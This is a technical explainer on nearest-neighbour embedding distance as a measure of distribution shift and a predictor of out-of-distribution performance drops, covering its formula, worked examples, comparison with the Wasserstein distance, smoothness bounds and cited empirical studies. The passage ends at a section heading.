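# Nearest-neighbour embedding distance as a measure of distribution shift and a predictor of out-of-distribution performance

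## What the distance measures and how it is computed

Nearest-neighbour embedding distance measures how far a set of new data lies from a machine-learning model's training data. To compute it, researchers turn every example into a vector, find the training examples closest to each new example, and average the distances. They use the result to detect that the data have changed and to predict how much worse the model will do on the new data, two uses that are easy to confuse.

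A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later works on. Shifts are common, for example when hospitals buy new scanners or customers change their habits. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Models often do worse on OOD data. The performance drop is the in-distribution performance minus the OOD performance on the same metric. A classifier with 90% accuracy on in-distribution images and 70% on OOD images has a drop of 20 percentage points.

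Computing that drop requires the correct answers (the labels) for the new data, and labels tend to come late or never. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a lender, who learns of a default months after making the loan, and of a fraud that may be discovered only through a later chargeback. In the meantime, engineers monitor the inputs, which are available immediately, and treat a change in them as a warning. Leest and colleagues note that such warnings correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance. The practical question is whether unlabelled data can be used to predict how far performance will fall.

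*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a common way of turning a measure of shift into a prediction of a trained model's accuracy. The method uses several labelled datasets. For each one, it computes a descriptor of the dataset's shift from the training set and records the model's true accuracy. It then fits a function from descriptor to accuracy and applies it to a new, unlabelled dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance is about the simplest descriptor possible, a single number with a plain geometric meaning.

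### Embeddings and two kinds of shift

The distance is measured between embeddings because distances between raw inputs are often uninformative. Two photographs of the same dog, for example, can differ in nearly every pixel. An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to an input, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers from one of the model's inner layers. Inputs the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. The embeddings can come from a different model than the one being evaluated. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, took embeddings from CodeBERT, a small language model for source code, and used them partly to rank the errors of a much larger model.

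Let $X$ be an input and $Y$ its correct answer. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) states this formally as $P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{new}}(X)$ and $P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X)$. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes.

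Leest and colleagues give an example that shows why this difference matters. A music-streaming model predicts which subscribers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening falls because people are listening less, more of them will cancel, but the relation between listening and cancelling may well still hold, which would make this a covariate shift. If recorded listening falls because a faulty database join fills in zeros for some active users, many subscribers who look inactive are happy with the service, so the relation between recorded listening and cancelling has changed. If the recorded inputs are identical in the two cases, every distance computed from them will be the same, even if the model's accuracy differs.

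### The formula and its variants

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, give the general formula. They devised it for comparing generated images with real ones, but it applies to any two sets. For new examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a training set, and an embedding function $f$, it reads

$$d_k(\text{new} \to \text{train}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert f(x_i)-f(y_{i,j})\rVert_2\right],$$

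where $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th nearest training example to $x_i$. The inner average is the score of one new example, and the outer average is the score of the dataset. The neighbourhood size $k$ is the number of nearest training examples that enter each inner average. At $k=1$ only the single closest one counts, and since a larger $k$ adds neighbours that are farther away, the value can only stay the same or rise.

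The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Many studies use cosine distance instead:

$$D_{\cos}(u,v) = 1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, and ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Madan and colleagues use it with $k=1$ and call it "closest cosine distance", and Ievtushenko and colleagues use it with $k$ from 1 to 100.

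When every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. This follows from the identity $\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2 = 2-2\,a\cdot b$, which *Fast Approximate ℓp Chamfer Distance via Lopsided Embeddings and Structured JL* (Feng and Woodruff, 2026) uses. Euclidean and cosine distance therefore pick the same nearest neighbours, but their averages can still rank two datasets differently, because taking the square root compresses large distances more than small ones.

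Definitions also differ in how they combine the distances. *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (Bakshi, Indyk and colleagues, 2023) sums the distances, while Vashist and colleagues average them. A sum grows with the number of new examples, so only the average can be compared between datasets of different sizes. Bakshi and colleagues also note that some definitions square each distance, which gives a few remote examples far more weight.

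### A worked example

Take three training points, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,4), and two new points, (1,1) and (4,4). Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. The Euclidean distances are:

| New point | to (0,0) | to (1,0) | to (0,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| (4,4) | √32 ≈ 5.66 | 5 | 4 |

At $k=1$, we use only the smallest entry in each row. The nearest training point to (1,1) is (1,0), at distance 1, and the nearest to (4,4) is (0,4), at distance 4. The new-to-training distance is the mean of these two distances, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

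At $k=2$, each row contributes the average of its two smallest entries. For (1,1) that is (1 + 1.41)/2 ≈ 1.21, and for (4,4) it is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. The dataset's score is (1.21 + 4.5)/2 ≈ 2.85.

The training-to-new distance is the average of the smallest value in each column. The nearest new point to each of the three training points is (1,1), at distances 1.41, 1 and 3.16, so the average is 5.58/3 ≈ 1.86. The two distances differ because the outlying new point, (4,4), contributes a distance of 4 to the new-to-training average but is not the nearest neighbour of any training point.

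Cosine distance scores the same points differently. The training point (0,0) has no direction, so it must be left out. The points (1,1) and (4,4) lie in the same direction, at 45 degrees to both remaining training points, so each scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The point (4,4) is therefore no farther out than (1,1), although its Euclidean distance is larger. This is a fault only if the length of an embedding matters for the task.

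### Two directions, and why one is enough

The measure comes from computer vision. Vashist and colleagues trace it to work on matching image outlines in the 1970s and 1980s, and it later became a standard way to compare point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that describe an object's surface. A point cloud has no list saying which point in one cloud corresponds to which in the other, and nearest neighbours supply a substitute. The classical Chamfer distance adds the two one-sided distances at $k=1$:

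$$d_{\text{Chamfer}} = d_1(\text{new} \to \text{train}) + d_1(\text{train} \to \text{new}).$$

The symmetric distance in the worked example is 2.5 + 1.86 = 4.36. Symmetry makes sense when comparing two shapes, since a missing chair leg and an extra chair leg are both errors.

The new-to-training distance is large when new examples fall in regions where the training set has few or no examples. The training-to-new distance is large when the new data leave parts of the training set uncovered, which does not necessarily harm performance. For example, a classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object may still perform well if it is used only on cats.

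Vashist and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two cleanly. They took real photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, as the reference set, and compared them with other real ImageNet photographs from fewer and fewer classes. With the reference photographs in the role of training data, the new-to-training distance hardly moved as the number of classes fell from 1,000 to 100, going from 11.21 to 11.15. The training-to-new distance rose from 10.09 to 12.99. (They call the new-to-training distance "Chamfer-Fidelity" and the reverse "Chamfer-Coverage", because their interest is in whether generated images look real and cover the variety of real ones.)

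This also means the one-sided measure can miss shifts that lower accuracy. Another experiment kept all the classes but raised the share of images from one group of 100 classes from 10% to 90%. The new-to-training distance again barely changed, from 11.21 to 11.23, while the reverse distance rose from 10.09 to 11.14. A model that was weak on those 100 classes would have lost a good deal of accuracy with almost no change in the new-to-training distance.

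Sample size is another reason to keep the new-to-training distance, which is computed by finding each new example's nearest neighbour in the training set. A one-sided distance depends on how densely examples fill the searched set, and the training set is usually large and stays the same from one batch to the next. For the training-to-new distance, the searched set is the new data, so a small batch leaves most training examples without a close match even if nothing has shifted.

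The term "Chamfer distance" can mislead readers because it has more than one meaning. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, report that language researchers also use it for the average distance from each example to its nearest neighbour within a single dataset. This measures how spread out that dataset is, rather than comparing it with another.

### The need for an in-distribution baseline

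The scale of a nearest-neighbour distance depends on the embedding model and the metric, so a value of 10 can't be called large or small by itself. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 real ImageNet photographs with 10,000 others from the same source, so there was no shift between the two sets. At $k=1$, the Euclidean distance was 10.65 with embeddings from Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and 31.83 with embeddings from the largest version of DINOv2, a newer image model. With the Inception-v3 embeddings, the cosine distance was 0.62 and the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate) was 315.10. None of these values is near zero, because even the closest match in the other set is a different photograph.

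The distance also depends on the number of examples in the searched set. When Vashist and colleagues searched through 50,000 real photographs instead of 10,000, the distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56, although the kind of data did not change. Increasing the number of photographs whose nearest neighbours they looked for had almost no effect.

The remedy is to hold back some in-distribution data, leave them out of the training set, and compute their distance to it with the same embedding, the same $k$ and the same distance function. What counts as evidence of shift is the excess over that baseline:

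$$\Delta = d_k(\text{new} \to \text{train}) - d_k(\text{held-out} \to \text{train}).$$

Ievtushenko and colleagues measured this distance for models that decide whether a piece of C or C++ code contains a security flaw. In-distribution test functions had an average cosine distance of about 0.49 to their nearest training example. Functions from software projects absent from the training set, and functions with unfamiliar kinds of fix, averaged about 0.65, and functions with flaws disclosed in a later period averaged 0.705. An average of 0.65 is only about 0.16 above the in-distribution figure, so reading it without that baseline would exaggerate how much the new code differs from the old.

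The held-out data serve as the baseline for the distance and, because they are labelled, also provide the in-distribution accuracy from which the drop is subtracted.

Research on the privacy of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) also compares nearest-neighbour distances with a baseline, but the concern there is that a synthetic record lies too close to a real person's record, rather than too far away. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a baseline computed by splitting the real records into two sets and measuring the distance from each record in one set to the closest record in the other. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) calls a distance on its own an absolute metric and a distance compared with such a baseline a relative metric. It lists distances between pairs of training records as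 an alternative to a holdout set.

When the training set is measured against itself, the search for each example's nearest neighbour has to exclude the example itself, which is at distance zero. In the worked example, the points (0,0) and (1,0) are 1 apart and (0,4) is 4 from its nearest neighbour, so the baseline average is 2. The new points' score of 2.5 is only a quarter higher. Excluding the example itself may not be enough when training examples come in clumps, such as several frames from one video, because each has a near-copy close by and the baseline comes out too low.

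Ecologists met that problem when mapping from scattered field samples. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) compute a "dissimilarity index" for each new location by dividing its distance to the nearest training point by the average distance between all pairs of training points. They measure distance in environmental variables such as temperature and rainfall, weighted by their importance to the model, rather than in embeddings. Without the weights, the average pairwise distance in the worked example is (1 + 4 + 4.12)/3 ≈ 3.04, which gives (1,1) an index of 0.33 and (4,4) an index of 1.32.

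Meyer and Pebesma set a cutoff for the index using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the part left out. They also compute an index for each training point, but measure distances only to training points outside its own left-out part, so that the distances match the conditions under which the cross-validation error was measured. Over 972 simulated mapping tasks, a cutoff at the 95th percentile of these values worked best. The model's error was on average almost equal to the cross-validation error below the cutoff and considerably higher above it. The version they published in 2021 uses a different cutoff, which *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for assessing spatial models, gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. This change suggests that any such cutoff is largely a matter of convention.

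### The cost of the search

An exact search compares every new example with every training example. With $n$ new examples, $m$ training examples and $d$ numbers in each embedding, the work grows in proportion to $nmd$. For 100,000 examples on each side, that means ten billion pairs. Graphics processors (GPUs) handle the comparisons as large matrix multiplications, and Vashist and colleagues needed 4.20 seconds on a single GPU, with embeddings of 2,048 numbers. That excludes the time to produce the embeddings, which every method of this kind requires.

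Exact search takes a lot of computation when the training set has a billion examples. An index can reduce this by directing each search towards likely neighbours. Scoring only a random sample of the new examples also reduces it. The sample's average distance is an unbiased estimate of the full average, but Bakshi and colleagues show that if a few very distant examples make up much of the total, a small sample will probably miss them.

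Their own algorithm avoids this by sampling unevenly. It first estimates each new example's nearest-neighbour distance by hashing, a fast way of sorting vectors into buckets so that close vectors tend to share one. These estimates are never too small, and on average they are too large by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The algorithm then samples examples with probability proportional to their estimates, so remote examples come up more often. It computes the exact nearest-neighbour distance for each sampled example and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

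The estimate is within a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true value with 99% probability, and computing it takes time proportional to $nd\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ for two sets of up to $n$ points. On collections of a billion vectors, the method ran up to 50 times faster than an optimised exact search. An error of a few per cent would not change which distance is larger in a comparison like 0.49 against 0.65, but it could hide a slight shift.

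Feng and Indyk (2025) cut the time further in *Even Faster Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance*, replacing the factor $\log n$ with $\log\log n + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ for Manhattan distance. Feng and Woodruff achieved the same for Euclidean distance. For a billion points, $\log n$ is about 30 and $\log\log n$ about 5 in base 2, but the practical saving depends on constant factors.

All these fast algorithms estimate the total distance but leave most individual distances unknown. Bakshi and colleagues show that, if a popular conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can find a near-optimal neighbour for every point in much less time than it takes to compare all pairs. Scoring each example therefore probably requires a full nearest-neighbour search.

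### Scoring an example and scoring a dataset

The formula contains a score for each example and a score for the whole dataset, and studies differ in which one they test. An example's score can help to decide whether to trust one prediction. The dataset's score can help to forecast a drop in performance, which has to be measured over many predictions because a single one is either right or wrong. Averaging also hides differences between the individual scores. In the worked example, the dataset's score is 2.5, but its two points score 1 and 4.

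Studies of single examples mostly report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking. If two shifted examples have distances of 0.7 and 0.5, and two in-distribution examples have distances of 0.6 and 0.3, the shifted example has the larger distance in three of the four pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75.

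The distance's AUROC depends on which examples count as positive. In the code study by Ievtushenko and colleagues, the best setting reached an average AUROC of 0.739 when the positives were shifted examples. When the positives were a classifier's wrong predictions, the distance in that classifier's own embeddings reached only 0.593. The 0.739 therefore measures shift detection rather than failure prediction.

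The same classifier's accuracy looks far more predictable for groups of functions than for single functions. Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance into ten bins of equal size. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest bin and 47.9% in the farthest. This gap is compatible with an AUROC of 0.593 because every bin contains both right and wrong answers, and distance does little to separate them within a bin. However, the researchers formed these bins by distance, and a new real-world dataset will usually contain both near and far examples.

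For whole datasets, the usual statistic is the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by distance with the ranking by performance drop and runs from −1 to 1. If four shifted datasets have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and performance drops of 2, 5, 4 and 20 points, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two datasets, and the correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the largest drop were 60 points instead of 20. A high value therefore means that ranking datasets by distance gives roughly the right order of difficulty. Forecasting a drop in percentage points also requires fitting distances to known drops.

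If larger distances go with worse results, distance correlates positively with the performance drop and negatively with performance itself, which is the quantity Madan and colleagues use. With only four datasets, distance would rank them perfectly by chance one time in 24.

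## What theory says the distance can and cannot bound

A model's loss measures how bad its predictions are, for example by squared error. If the loss varies slowly across the embedding space, it can't be much higher on a new example than on a nearby training example. This argument is the main theoretical reason to expect nearest-neighbour distance to predict performance, but the guarantee it gives depends on more than the distance.

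### The smoothness bound

Let $g(z)$ be the model's expected loss on inputs with embedding $z$. Suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that $|g(z)-g(z')| \le L\lVert z-z'\rVert$ for any two embeddings. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, and $L$ its Lipschitz constant. If $z_i$ is the embedding of a new example and $t_i$ is the embedding of its nearest training example, then

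$$g(z_i) \le g(t_i) + L\,\lVert z_i-t_i\rVert.$$

Averaging over the $n$ new examples turns the last term into the one-sided distance at $k=1$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(z_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(t_i) + L\,d_1(\text{new}\to\text{train}).$$

The average loss on the new data is therefore at most the average loss at their nearest training neighbours plus $L$ times the distance. With $L=0.5$, a neighbour loss of 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, the new loss is at most 0.2. The same steps work for a larger $k$ if the neighbour loss is also an average over $k$ neighbours.

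*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023), a paper on learning to act from recorded data, proves the inequality for a single example. Its proof starts from the slightly stronger fact that the inequality holds for every training example, not only the nearest. The tightest limit is therefore the smallest value of loss plus $L$ times distance among the training examples. With $L=1$, a neighbour at distance 0.1 with a loss of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.6, while another at distance 0.3 with a loss of 0.1 gives 0.4.

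A training example counts in the neighbour loss once for every new example that has it as nearest neighbour. Some therefore count many times and others never, unlike in the average training loss, where each counts once.

Researchers in active learning, who choose which examples to have labelled, use the same argument. The main theorem in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) assumes that the model has zero loss on its labelled examples. The neighbour loss is therefore zero, and the bound on the loss for unlabelled examples depends only on distance. The theorem uses the largest nearest-neighbour distance, not the average, so one remote example can set the bound. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) relaxes this by requiring only a share of the examples to lie within a given radius and allowing the maximum loss for the rest.

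A large network can reach zero training loss by memorising its training labels, including the wrong ones, and its expected loss $g$ at those points is then above zero.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Two things can make $g$ differ between neighbouring embeddings: the model's prediction and the correct answer. Suppose there are $C$ classes and the loss never exceeds $M$. Suppose also that, per unit of distance, the loss for a fixed answer changes by at most $\lambda_\ell$ and the probability of each class by at most $\lambda_\eta$. Then the inequality holds with

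$$L = \lambda_\ell + C M \lambda_\eta.$$

*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) lists among the active-learning theorem's assumptions that the loss is smooth for a fixed answer and that the correct answers vary smoothly. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) assume only the first. Their proof also needs the second, because even a perfectly smooth model's loss rises suddenly where the correct answer flips and the model's prediction doesn't.

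$L$ can be very large. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a small classifier for three classes of points in a square ten units wide. Its Lipschitz constant was between about 136 and 389, and its output changed fastest near the boundaries between classes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, changes at most √2 times as fast as the scores a classifier produces. Even with the lower figure, the guarantee limits the rise in loss over a distance of 0.01 only to 1.92, which is more than the total loss of 1.10 from giving all three classes equal probability.

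For a large network, nobody knows $L$ exactly. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025), which uses a bound of this type, calls computing $L$ infeasible in practice. The exception is when the embedding comes from just before a final linear layer. The largest singular value of that layer's weight matrix then limits how fast the scores can change.

The error rate raises a separate difficulty because it isn't smooth. A classifier's answer changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes, and its expected error usually jumps there too. The guarantee therefore applies to a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and bounds the error rate only loosely. Every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69.

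The guarantee also applies to the whole distance, not to the excess over an in-distribution baseline. In the code study by Ievtushenko and colleagues, unshifted test functions had an average cosine distance of 0.49, which corresponds to an average Euclidean distance of up to 0.99 between vectors of length 1. With $L=1$, a loss that ranges from 0 to 1 could rise by almost its full range without any shift. Subtracting the baseline is a reasonable practical correction, but the difference no longer bounds the rise in loss.

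Finally, the relation between embeddings and correct answers has to stay the same. Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, but the relation between embeddings and answers can change if the embedding discards something the answer depends on. Suppose an embedding ignores colour and the task is to recognise ripe tomatoes. If 90% of the training tomatoes are ripe, a model that uses only the embedding will label every tomato ripe and be wrong 10% of the time. In a new batch that is 90% unripe, it will be wrong 90% of the time. The distance is still zero because the embeddings are identical, and the correct answer for each photograph has not changed. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) handles such cases by adding a term for the lost information to its bound on the error on new data.

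The same problem can arise when the embeddings come from a different model than the one under evaluation. Two inputs with the same embedding may get different predictions from the evaluated model. In that case $g$ averages over both inputs, and a shift from one to the other can change the loss without changing any distance.

### Why the Wasserstein distance bounds the drop

A bound on the change from the average training loss has to count every training example equally. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does this. It is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Each of the $n$ new examples starts with mass $1/n$, and each of the $m$ training examples, with embeddings $s_1,\dots,s_m$, must receive exactly $1/m$. A transport plan specifies the mass $\gamma_{ij}$ that moves from new example $i$ to training example $j$.

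The one-sided distance never exceeds the Wasserstein distance, because no mass can travel less far than to its nearest training example. For every plan,

$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\lVert z_i-s_j\rVert \;\ge\; \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_j\gamma_{ij}\Big)\min_j\lVert z_i-s_j\rVert$$

$$=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min_j\lVert z_i-s_j\rVert \;=\; d_1(\text{new}\to\text{train}).$$

This bound holds for every transport plan, so it holds for the one that moves points the shortest average distance, which is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. The bound fails for $k > 1$ because two identical datasets have a Wasserstein distance of zero, but each example's second-nearest neighbour is usually at a nonzero distance.

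In the earlier example with three training points and two new ones, the one-sided distance was 2.5. The Wasserstein distance is larger, at 2.80, because each new point carries half the mass but each training point can receive only a third. The point (4,4) can send only part of its mass to its nearest neighbour (0,4), and the rest must move 5 units to (1,0).

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the one-sided distance doesn't limit how much mass each training example may receive. Bakshi and colleagues note that many applications use it as a faster substitute for the Wasserstein distance. *Approximate Algorithms for Chamfer Distance Under Translation* (2026) shows that if every new example has a different nearest neighbour, the one-sided distance equals a form of the earth mover's distance that may leave training examples unused. In general, a small one-sided distance doesn't imply a small Wasserstein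 distance, as *Point-set Distances for Learning Representations of 3D Point Clouds* (2021) points out for the symmetric Chamfer distance.

The limit on each training example is what makes the Wasserstein distance bound the change in loss. For any transport plan,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(z_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g(s_j) = \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\big[g(z_i)-g(s_j)\big]$$

$$\le\; L\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\lVert z_i-s_j\rVert.$$

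With the transport plan that has the smallest average distance, the increase is at most $L\,W_1$. The first equality holds only because each training example has weight exactly $1/m$ in the sum. Nearest-neighbour matching can give examples other weights, and the sum is then the neighbour loss instead.

### When only the proportions change

The difference between the one-sided distance and the Wasserstein distance matters most when the new data contain familiar examples in unfamiliar proportions. Suppose the training data are 90% type A and 10% type B, the new data are 10% type A and 90% type B, and each type sits at a single point in the embedding space, with the two points 1 apart. Every new example coincides with a training example, so the one-sided distance is 0. The Wasserstein distance is 0.8, because 80% of the mass has to move a distance of 1.

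Now suppose the model's error is 2% on type A and 40% on type B. Its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% on the training distribution and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2% on the new data, an increase of 30.4 percentage points even though the nearest-neighbour distance is zero.

Both guarantees hold here. The error changes by 0.38 between the two points, so $L=0.38$, and the Wasserstein bound gives 5.8% + 0.38 × 0.8 = 36.2%, which equals the true error. The smoothness bound also gives 36.2%, but all of it comes from the neighbour loss, so looking only at the distance misses it. In principle, one can estimate the neighbour loss without new labels by finding neighbours in a labelled held-out set and averaging the model's loss on them.

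Adding the training-to-new distance doesn't solve the problem, because it is also zero. Limiting the mass that each location may receive from another can solve it. *Low-Complexity Data-Parallel Earth Mover's Distance Approximations* (2018) describes a compromise of this kind, which takes less computation than the full Wasserstein distance. If the examples of each type form one pile, only 0.1 of mass can move from the new type-B pile to the training type-B pile. The other 0.8 has to move to type A, which recovers the full distance of 0.8.

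The two-type example is close to a test by Vashist and colleagues, in which one group of 100 ImageNet classes grows from 10% to 90% of the photographs. The table shows the intermediate steps at $k=3$. An even set of 10,000 photographs serves as the training data, and the reweighted set of 50,000 serves as the new data. For contrast, the table also includes the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings.

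| Share of the 100 classes | New-to-training | Training-to-new | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 11.21 | 10.09 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 11.21 | 10.14 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 11.21 | 10.26 | 7.72 |
| 70% | 11.21 | 10.49 | 15.55 |
| 90% | 11.23 | 11.14 | 26.64 |

The reverse distance rises slowly at first, by less than 2% when the share reaches 50%, five times the original. It rises because the number of photographs in each of the other 900 classes falls from about 50 to fewer than six, so the even set's photographs of those classes have fewer close matches. The rise reflects sparse sampling more than the proportions themselves, and it would be smaller if the new dataset were larger. Vashist and colleagues did not measure any classifier's accuracy in this test, so it shows only that the new-to-training distance can miss such a shift.

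The distance reflects the shift better when the roles are reversed. If the set dominated by 100 classes is the training data and the even set is new, the new-to-training distance is 11.14, compared with 10.09 for an even training set of the same size. Training data often covers a rare type sparsely, so new examples of that type lie farther from their nearest training examples. The two-type example is an extreme case because it places each type at a single point, which rules out this effect.

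### Changed answers and ignored directions

The change in loss splits exactly into three parts. With $g$ for the expected loss under the old relation between embeddings and answers, and $g_{\text{new}}$ for the expected loss under the new one,

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_{\text{new}}(z_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g(s_j) ={}& \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(t_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g(s_j)\Big]\\ &+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[g(z_i)-g(t_i)\big]\\ &+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[g_{\text{new}}(z_i)-g(z_i)\big].\end{aligned}$$

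The top line is the effect of changed proportions, the middle line is the effect of moving away from the nearest neighbours, and the bottom line is the effect of changed answers. The one-sided distance bounds only the middle line, whose magnitude is at most $L\,d_1$. The distance can predict the total reliably only if the other two effects are small or grow with the distance.

In a pure concept shift, such as the music-streaming example, only the answers change, so no distance between inputs, including the Wasserstein distance, can detect the shift. If the correct answer to every yes-or-no question flips, a model with 5% error would then have 95% error, while the distance would be zero. The same problem arises in the tomato example, where discarding colour turns a covariate shift in the photographs into a concept shift in the embeddings.

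Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also point out that when new inputs lie where the training distribution has none, "the correct answer under the old relation" is undefined, and $g$ can take any value. They solve this by comparing each new example's answer with the answers of the training examples it is matched to in a transport plan.

Conversely, the distance can be large without any drop in performance. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and both the model's prediction and the correct answer depend only on the first. Moving all the data 100 units along the second coordinate makes the distance roughly 100 and leaves the loss unchanged. The bound still holds, but it is far above the actual loss. Trained networks have many such directions. A linear layer that turns an embedding of 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes ignores at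 least 1,048 independent directions.

Removing the ignored directions before measuring distance would prevent these false alarms, much as Meyer and Pebesma weight each environmental variable by its importance to their model. But the model may ignore a direction that affects the correct answer, for instance because it hardly varied in the training data. Shifts along that direction would then leave the distance unchanged, even though the model can't handle them.

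### Bounds for trained networks

Several recent theorems use the Wasserstein distance to limit the error of neural networks. Chen and Xia's is the most general. Their bound reads

$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{con}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{cov}}$ is a slightly modified Wasserstein distance between the inputs or their embeddings, and $S_{\text{con}}$ is the average difference between the correct answers of matched examples. $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model, while $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ measure how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the correct answer, respectively. The theorem holds for noisy labels and most kinds of loss. $S_{\text{con}}$ can be positive even under pure covariate shift, because matched examples are different inputs and may have different correct answers.

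Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a public contest to predict the stability of mutated enzymes. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others, measuring distances between 20 input features rather than embeddings. The bound was mostly just above the actual error, close enough to be numerically useful. But much of the failure on new families came from changes in the correct answers, which can't be measured without labels for the new data. They also tested the bound on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, using 2,048-dimensional embeddings. It was considerably looser on PACS but still rose and fell with the error.

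Sampling is one reason the bounds are loose. Two samples from the same distribution have a positive Wasserstein distance, and Chen and Xia note that in $d$ dimensions this bias shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for samples of size $N$. In 70 dimensions, one of their test settings, halving the bias would take $2^{70}$ times as much data. They correct for it by subtracting distances between two halves of the same dataset, which is similar to using an in-distribution baseline.

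The relevant $d$ can be much smaller than the number of coordinates in the embedding. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in which $d$ is roughly the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy. Their theorem concerns the gap between training loss and expected loss on the same distribution, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. They assume that the embeddings lie in a bounded region and that both the model and the best possible predictor are Lipschitz. The bound contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so it is more useful for explaining why a low effective dimension helps than for predicting a loss.

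Anjidani and colleagues use the Wasserstein bound to decide whether to replace a model with one trained on shifted data. They assume pure covariate shift and an embedding that neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. In place of the true $L$, they use a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the loss's rate of change on held-out examples. The loss may change faster elsewhere, so the result is no longer a strict guarantee. They describe the bound's values as conservative and rely on its ranking. Across 20 candidate replacements for an image classifier, a score derived from the bound had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the actual increase in loss on the original data. The score also includes how much the two models' outputs differ, so the correlation is weak evidence about distance alone. A simple measure of the model's confidence had a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value.

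*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (Wang, Chang and Wu, 2025) derives a bound on a transformer's squared error under distribution shift. Wang and colleagues assume that the correct answer varies smoothly, that inputs lie in a bounded region, and that the model's derivatives of every order grow at a controlled rate. Even as the Wasserstein distance approaches zero, the bound allows three times the in-distribution error. Its main term provides no reduction once the distance exceeds 1, and their estimated distances for an arithmetic task start at 2. In small experiments with GPT-2, the error grew with the size of the shift in roughly the predicted shape, but they chose the constants to show that shape. They describe the bounds as qualitative guides rather than predictive tools.

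## Sweeps of neighbourhood size, training-set size and embedding

Computing a nearest-neighbour distance requires a neighbourhood size $k$, a training set to search and an embedding. Theory does not determine the best choices, because the smoothness bound holds for any $k$ and any embedding, with a constant $L$ that depends on both. Researchers therefore run sweeps, comparing the distance across a range of settings. Most of these sweeps measure how well the distance separates shifted from unshifted examples, or how stable its value is. The best setting for separation may not be the best for predicting a performance drop.

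### What a larger neighbourhood changes

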